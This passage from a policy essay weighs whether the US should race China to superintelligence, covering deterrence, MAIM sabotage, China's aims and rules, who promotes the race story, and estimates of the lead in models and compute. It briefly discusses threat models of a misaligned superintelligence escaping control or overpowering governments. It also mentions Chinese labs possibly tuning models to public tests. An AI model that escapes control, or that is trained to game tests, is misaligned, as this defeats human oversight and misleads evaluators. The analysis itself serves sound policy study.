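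Timelines do affect views on chip policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau. According to Brookings, they think that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would struggle to imitate it quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

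Brookings accepts most of this reasoning but disagrees that superintelligence is close. If it isn't, Brookings argues, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. It points to GLM-5, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on domestic chips, and concludes that Trump may be right to allow sales of the H200.

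That conclusion doesn't follow from long timelines alone. Feith also wants strict controls, and his worries about precision warfare and surveillance don't depend on superintelligence. The Brookings argument challenges hawks like Sullivan, who justify the toughest controls by the prospect of a breakthrough. But if the AI Futures Project is right about timing, the same argument supports keeping those controls.

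### The case for a decisive advantage

Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage is "complete world domination", as Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis quotes him. The United States has had the world's strongest military for decades without meeting that standard.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would meet it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night on new technology. They could make decades of military progress very quickly. To show what such a lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost to opponents whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

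The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about seven months behind in AI. For that lead to be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, research would have to run roughly 34 to 51 times as fast as normal. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling and nobody agrees to slow it down. At that pace, which is ten times the normal one, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress.

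The lead might not stay at seven months, however. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that if AI automates AI research, the first country to have it could keep extending its lead. Copying and theft would shrink it. The hawks' case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on either extremely fast research or a growing lead, and reaching AGI guarantees neither.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disturbing their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome those deterrents, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. The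 paper adds that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, so an early victory might last.

### Why being first might not be enough

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict between nuclear powers.

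A country with superintelligence could escape this situation only with a first strike that left its enemy unable to retaliate or with a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are close to hopeless. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so no intelligence could be confident of the result. The other country could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed. If missile defences became good enough to stop its missiles, it could smuggle bombs into its opponent's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

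IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether tiny drones could block an enemy's missile launchers by setting off small explosions. It concludes that such an attack probably wouldn't succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

The weakest point in Fearon's argument is that countermeasures take time. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times as fast. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. In that scenario, before the last one first went to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond the level that planners expected at the end of its service life. A navy could respond, but it might be vulnerable for years first. Fearon accepts that if deterrents weakened, states would begin a costly and dangerous effort to restore them.

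Fearon also doubts there is much point in trying to define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. Fearon would answer that if we assume superintelligence could do anything, including brainwash generals, racing stops making sense too, because no safeguard would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it.

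Slow adoption is another obstacle. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone has built the factories, trained the soldiers and settled thousands of small disputes. Fearon suspects that the most important military benefits may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on government than on AI.

A rival might also steal the winning model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter in the same collection, says frontier companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by a shortage of computing power. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against today's AI agents. If they are right, a lead in chips would probably outlast a lead in models,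 and being first to train AGI would matter less than being able to run a great deal of it.

Finally, overwhelming power doesn't always get a country what it wants. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to install or keep the governments it preferred. The United States fought those wars under political and moral limits that a ruthless state might ignore, so the comparison is less reassuring about a Chinese victory in the AI race than an American one.

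Fearon's argument applies to the United States as well as China. If American submarines could still deter a China that reached superintelligence first, coming second would be bad but would not end American independence. In the formula for racing, this raises *a*, the value of authoritarian dominance. In the illustrative example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 was enough to make pacing the better choice.

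Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that AI could help a country seize territory its nuclear-armed rival doesn't consider vital. So a hawk who worries mainly about Taiwan still has a good reason to want better military AI than China's. That is a reason to keep up with China year after year, but it doesn't require reaching superintelligence first.

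### Having it both ways

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander complains that many people "want to have it both ways", calling AI just another technology when they discuss alignment but insisting on winning the race when they discuss China. He argues that winning the "race" for electricity or the car didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI. Being first would be decisive only if AI reached a threshold and then improved itself beyond recognition almost overnight. Alignment would also be most likely to fail in that case, because nobody could test or correct a system that was changing so fast.

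The charge fits some hawks better than others. Feith consistently treats AI as an industrial revolution, and Alexander grants that even an ordinary technology might determine who wins a badly timed war. Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as both decisive and dangerous. He wants a healthy lead partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it for alignment work.

Bessent's position is closer to the one Alexander criticizes. He worries about who will have AGI but dismisses the companies' warnings as exaggerated. He could be consistent if he believes that AGI will be both extremely powerful and easy to control. But that is a claim about alignment, so he would need to support it with evidence about AI systems rather than about China.

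Alexander's argument also leaves out a middle case, in which AI takes a year or two to go from automated coding to superintelligence. That might give engineers enough time to correct their mistakes and still be fast enough to make a modest lead decisive. A hawk who expects this can consistently fear both a Chinese victory and a misaligned AI. But the engineers would have to use that time, so this hawk should want to slow down at some point before superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner does.

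Safety advocates can be inconsistent in the opposite direction. If they believe that a misaligned superintelligence could overpower every government on Earth, they can't easily use Fearon to show that a controlled one couldn't overpower China. Mateusz offers a partial answer, which is that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably change the world order in one country's favour. Destroying things is usually easier than ruling them, but anyone who relies on this difference needs to explain why an AI would be capable of the first and not the second.

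### Sabotage and preventive war

Katzke and Futerman warn that a country expecting to lose the race might attack first, and governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

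Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by secretly degrading a training run and, if that failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that MAIM describes the present situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

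*Superintelligence Strategy* supports some forms of competition, and recommends that the United States make its own advanced chips and adopt AI weapons. But if it is right about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the argument for racing fails even if superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance, because rivals would stop any country that tried to get there first.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before it has suffered any harm, based on guesses about what is running in a rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds for escalation and monitoring rival projects among their "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. Without clear thresholds, a state can't know which training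 runs to avoid if it wants to prevent an attack.

Defences could also undermine the threat, because MAIM depends on everyone's projects remaining easy to sabotage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and hiding AGI facilities among the ways to avert an attack. Both are sensible precautions for any one country. Mueller also warns that states may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack. That makes it hard to deter sabotage by threatening to punish it, and a government might also blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure.

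Brundage suggests making threats less arbitrary by allowing a coalition to threaten security action only in extreme cases, and only against a state that has violated well-defined safety standards. Governments would then know what to avoid. But they would first have to agree on the standards, and MAIM appeals to people partly because it seems to work without an agreement.

Even Rendall and colleagues, who count war among the three great dangers of a race, are unsure that a government would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it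 could see its rival's AI undergoing rapid recursive self-improvement. If so, the danger would be greatest near the end of the race, when the leader had the most to gain from going faster.

A race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the more important AI becomes, the more the United States and China have at stake in their existing dispute over the island. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for passing over these dangers. His plan assumes that the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and can then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses.

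If Fearon is right, war should be less likely, since a country has no need to attack a rival that can't gain a decisive advantage. But as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. When Washington announces that it seeks "global AI dominance", it gives Beijing a reason to believe that dominance is possible.

### Could faster development make war less likely?

Kreps accepts that misjudgment is the main danger but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each government knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell what its rival has achieved or intends. States in this position tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker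 transition to AGI would make this period shorter.

She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and how their opponents would interpret each step. If several countries built such systems and tested them with common methods, their leaders might agree on the likely consequences of a move even when they disagreed about other matters.

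Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress. She assumes they would have access to published test results, estimates of computing power and other signs of each country's capabilities, but not to the models themselves. She admits that a country might put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rival. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would make disclosure harder still. Although a fast, secret race would leave governments less time to misjudge each other, they would also have less time to discover any mistakes.

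The Cold War example also fits her argument poorly. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba came after the first atomic bomb, so the dangerous period began when the weapon arrived. AGI's arrival might also begin a dangerous period if governments remained unsure who had it, what it could do and how soon a stronger version would follow.

Kreps had in mind AGI arriving in 15 to 30 years, and a race could cut far more time from a wait that long than from a wait of two years. If the AI Futures Project is right, the period she fears will be short even without a race, so shortening it further would bring little benefit. Published tests and records of computing power would reduce the uncertainty however fast AI develops, so her argument supports openness more strongly than it supports racing.

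## Whether China is racing, and what it wants from advanced AI

Game-theory models of the race usually assume that both countries want to win it. That is a fair assumption about the United States, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". China's aims are less clear. Someone who says that China is racing might mean that it is trying to build AGI or superintelligence, that it would use such AI to dominate other countries, or that it would carry on if the United States slowed down. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Even if China had no interest in superintelligence, for example, it might still refuse to slow down because it would see no danger in continuing.

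### Whether China is trying to build AGI

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing a race. In 2018, Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

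Those are the ambitions of a country that wants to lead an important industry. Later plans are mostly about putting AI to use. "AI Plus", which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet Plus initiative of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through many industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, Beijing does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may be thinking of software that works in many industries.

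China's spending also looks more like an industrial policy than a sprint. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a much larger sum of state finance, the 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) that the state-owned Bank of China announced for AI. But that figure doesn't show how much, if any, would go into training frontier models.

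The companies are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in November that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would be awkward for safety advocates, because people who expect AI to match humans but not far surpass them have a strong reason to build it and less reason to fear it.

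Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for AGI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that it was unclear whether the top leaders wanted it.

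Hawks can accept most of these facts. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China is "expressly focused on adoption". In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he argues that China spreads the AI it can make because it lacks enough advanced chips to lead at the frontier. He quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI".

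On this view, China's stated aims are a poor guide to what it will do when AGI looks close, because plans are easy to write and replace. Aschenbrenner expected the CCP to eventually "wake up" to AGI, and there are signs that it has at least begun to think about it. In November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, discussed the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" and warned of the danger. But leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible might also want to achieve it first.

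One of the critics' explanations for China's restraint supports the hawks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make no sense for them. If so, China's restraint may last only as long as the shortage does. But this supports withholding chips more than it supports racing, since it implies that chip controls are part of what keeps China from racing.

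If hawks dismiss China's modest plans because statements are easy to fake, they should also give little weight to Xi's order to take the high ground. Spending and construction are harder to fake, and at present they suggest that the Chinese state is not making an all-out attempt at AGI.

But a Chinese company could reach AGI without a state project, just as OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing it without orders from the American government. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Zhou Li, writing for a Chinese reading society that September, reported that it ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. Zhou calls AI first of all a tool for raising productivity, but a company that keeps improving such tools may reach AGI even if Beijing never makes it a national goal.

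### Whether China would use AI to dominate others

Chhabra told the senators that the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. His main evidence is a strategy called dual circulation, which aims to free China from dependence on foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. He also cites military-civil fusion, a doctrine of channelling commercial technology into the armed forces and intelligence services. He interprets Xi's talk of changes unseen in a century as a sign of "revolutionary geopolitical ambition".

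That last piece of evidence is weak, because the phrase seems to suit a speech about partnership as well as one about rivalry. Xi used it in a July 2026 speech calling for global cooperation on AI, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

China's record in Xinjiang and on Taiwan is more serious. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The authorities also built an extensive surveillance system there. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan if the island secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. Hawks conclude that a government with this record should not have the world's most powerful technology.

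The usual reply is that none of this shows a plan for world domination. Xinjiang shows how the Party treats people it already rules, and Taiwan is territory it claims as its own. Dual circulation would give Beijing great leverage over its customers, but that falls far short of Bostrom's "complete world domination". Such leverage is enough to worry a hawk like Feith, who fears precision warfare and digital coercion, but the claim that Chinese superintelligence would end freedom everywhere needs further argument.

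A hawk might argue that a country could come to dominate the world without having planned to. No government has ever been able to rule the world at little risk to itself, so no government's past behaviour shows what it would do with that option. We have to guess from how governments use the power they already have, and the Party's treatment of its opponents at home is not encouraging. This seems right to me as far as it goes.

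This argument applies to some degree to any government, though. It supports keeping the Chinese government from getting superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China is pursuing superintelligence.

The significance of military-civil fusion, China's doctrine of drawing on civilian technology for its military, is also disputed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Americans largely misunderstand the doctrine, and that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Even if so, the doctrine is meant to draw on civilian companies, so their independence today is only limited reassurance that the military won't use their models. But the United States draws on its companies too, and the Pentagon has awarded Palantir, a data-analysis company, contracts worth up to $10 billion. Although the doctrine is good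 evidence that the Chinese army will get capable AI, it is poor evidence of how the army will use it.

China denies that it wants to dominate. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes a Defence Ministry spokesman saying in March 2026 that China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". He was criticising the United States, and a country that is behind has good reason to say this. Such denials, like the modest plans, are easy to make and so are weak evidence of what China wants.

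The Party's strongest motive may be domestic. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need gives the leadership reason to want AI that helps it watch its citizens, and to fear AI that nobody can control.

### How China received the calls to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay was a partial test of how China would respond to American restraint. Two days after it appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports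 that the state-owned *China Daily* compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Some Chinese commentators didn't believe the Americans would slow down at all. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". Many American hawks would say the same about China. If this suspicion is common in Beijing, the United States will get little in return for a slowdown that China can't observe.

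However, Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while Washington denied it advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. The Chinese replies are therefore much better evidence of how Beijing reacts to a slowdown combined with containment than of how it would react to an offer that bound both countries equally.

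There were hints of interest in such an offer. The same *China Daily* editorial said that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that, two weeks before Amodei's essay, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had said the United States must first prove that its companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The condition may have been meant to delay talks, but a federal law like the one Amodei proposed in November would partly meet it.

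Senior researchers were calmer than the newspapers but reached a similar conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where several of them discussed Amodei's second essay. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

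Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, noted that restricting only the dangerous systems is difficult because the companies that build leading models may not know in advance which one will cross a limit. Amodei's case for pacing rests on much the same worry. The panel also agreed with him that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and disagreed mainly about what to do.

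Nobody in these accounts said that China would slow down if the United States did so alone, so the best supported of the three claims about China is that it would keep going. How much that matters depends on what China would keep doing. A country that keeps putting AI into its factories is not necessarily on course to reach superintelligence first, and how quickly it could get there depends on how far behind it is.

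### What China's own rules require

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control" and for systems to keep AI under human control. In the same speech, he objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, collects many similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments, says there is no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so they don't show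 how widely officials share the worry.

On the day the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay, a Chinese standards body released an updated framework for AI safety. According to The Straits Times, the framework warns of a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance because the technology may escape human control. The *Qiushi* article in November went further, warning that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. As jacquesthibs notes, though, the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

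China's binding rules mostly address other dangers. China regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but has no comprehensive AI law. The government has been working on one since 2023 and said in May 2026 that it was speeding up. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, companies whose public services could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Their models must also respect "core socialist values". These rules don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not apply to a laboratory secretly using one model to build the next.

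China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a formal platform for influential experts, including Yao, Xue and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. They can bring concerns about advanced AI to the government's attention, but this does not give them the power to stop a training run.

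Chinese security officials tend to worry about AI as a threat to social and political order. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises an article by Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services. Fu complains that technology is advancing faster than institutions and asks for faster legislation on AI. The dangers he lists include deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. He also wants stronger central Party leadership and a national network that would use AI to monitor threats in real time. Safety advocates would welcome the faster legislation, while hawks would see the monitoring network as another surveillance tool.

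The blogger Hanania asks why China isn't already trying to slow AI, given how readily it uses state power against possible harms. His example is a Chinese version of a video-game trailer that blurred out smoking and cleavage. One possible answer is that the leadership doesn't yet consider loss of control a serious danger. In that case, better evidence might change its mind, and articles like the one in *Qiushi* matter. Another is that it sees the danger but thinks falling further behind the United States would be worse. Evidence about AI risk would then have little effect by itself, because Beijing would still want some assurance that the Americans were slowing down too.

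Chinese companies already have to follow rules on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that American lobbyists are wrong when they tell politicians, as they sometimes do, that China has little intention of regulating the technology. But China's current rules would do little to prevent the outcome that safety advocates fear most.

### Who tells the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts China's interest in AGI and also argues that the story of a race between the US and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as writing, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He adds that many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investments, looser regulation or political influence.

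One of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in American government funding, warning intelligence officials that his company had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, sometimes to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

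Politicians have adopted the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses frequently invoked rivalry between countries and linked unfettered AI development to American values. Several senators then did the same linking. By May 2025, senators from both parties were talking about beating China, while Altman asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

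Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for different policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for chip controls, Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and OpenAI has used it to ask for faster construction of data centres. Since the same rivalry can be used to support opposite policies, a politician learns very little about whether a policy would work from hearing that it is necessary to beat China.

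People who stand to profit from saying that China is racing may still be right. Their interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from them, and some exists. Xi himself has given instructions to seize the initiative in AI, and the 2017 plan came before most of the lobbying. But nearly a decade after Altman claimed that China had a Manhattan project, neither China's plans nor its spending support the claim.

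The critics also have connections. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a large donor to work on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. But it also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the export controls Transformer criticises, so it is hard to accuse either side of simple bias. Beijing also benefits from denying that there is a race, because it wants American chips and foreign customers for Chinese models.

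The critique is stronger against the claim that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence than against the more ordinary claim that China wants to lead the world in AI, which its leaders have said openly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some rivalry is inevitable. Their article described China as "not presently" racing to AGI, but it appeared before the five-year plan mentioned AGI and before Zhipu discussed self-training models.

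Rendall and colleagues warn that even if the race began as a fiction, China may feel compelled to join it if people come to believe in it. There is some evidence of this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The Insider reported that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers and complained that some countries were using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to technology.

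A hawk can accept all this and still want to race, because China would still be a rival even if American policy had provoked it. But if China is partly responding to American choices, a comparison of racing and pacing has to include how China would respond to each. If a slower United States alarmed Beijing less and China put less effort into catching up, pacing would reduce the American lead by less than it would if China's effort stayed the same. China could also put in more effort, if Beijing saw the slowdown as a chance to overtake the United States.

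## How large the US lead is, and whether slowing down would lose it

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is, which can be measured in at least three ways. Its best models are roughly seven months ahead of China's, and it has roughly ten times as much compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. In deployment, meaning how widely each country puts AI to use, each leads in different areas. People who look only at models may therefore think the lead is too small to risk, while those who look only at compute may think it is comfortable.

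### The lead in models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, on the Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. How long the follower will take to reach today's frontier depends on the compute and talent it will have from now on. That second gap matters more to a decision about slowing down, but it can only be forecast.

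Estimates of the gap tend to be shorter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which include most of China's best models. Mozilla put these models three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with its estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but the American and British governments jointly concluded that it was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

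Estimates of the lead vary partly because they rely on different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it eight months behind, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But Ihle's results on private tests are similar to CAISI's, so the longer estimates are probably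 closer to the truth for work that doesn't resemble a published exam.

The smallest estimates of the US lead are expressed as percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023, War on the Rocks reports. Arena users see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, and on everyday questions two good models can be hard to tell apart. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful, so a percentage gap depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

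Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar 3% gap in October on another test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But Tom's Hardware later found a 28% gap on a broader index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, where the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's scored 65. A test has little room left to separate the best models once they all score above 80 out of 100.

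Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch's estimate and puts the gap at about nine.

Sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. During 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that it was narrowing sharply, CAISI reported that it was widening, and Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Tom's Hardware reports that the public gap could now reach nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American labs have made their models harder to copy.

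### The lead in compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and Khan's report, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what they rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1.

As ChinaTalk reports it, IFP's ratio of 16 compares the compute of American and Chinese labs, whereas Parrack's ratio of 9 compares the countries' total compute, which includes many chips that no frontier lab uses. Both can be right if American labs' share of their country's compute is about 1.8 times Chinese labs' share of theirs, which is plausible given how much more money the American labs have. 80,000 Hours applies IFP's ratio to the two countries as a whole, which makes the estimates look more contradictory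 than they are.

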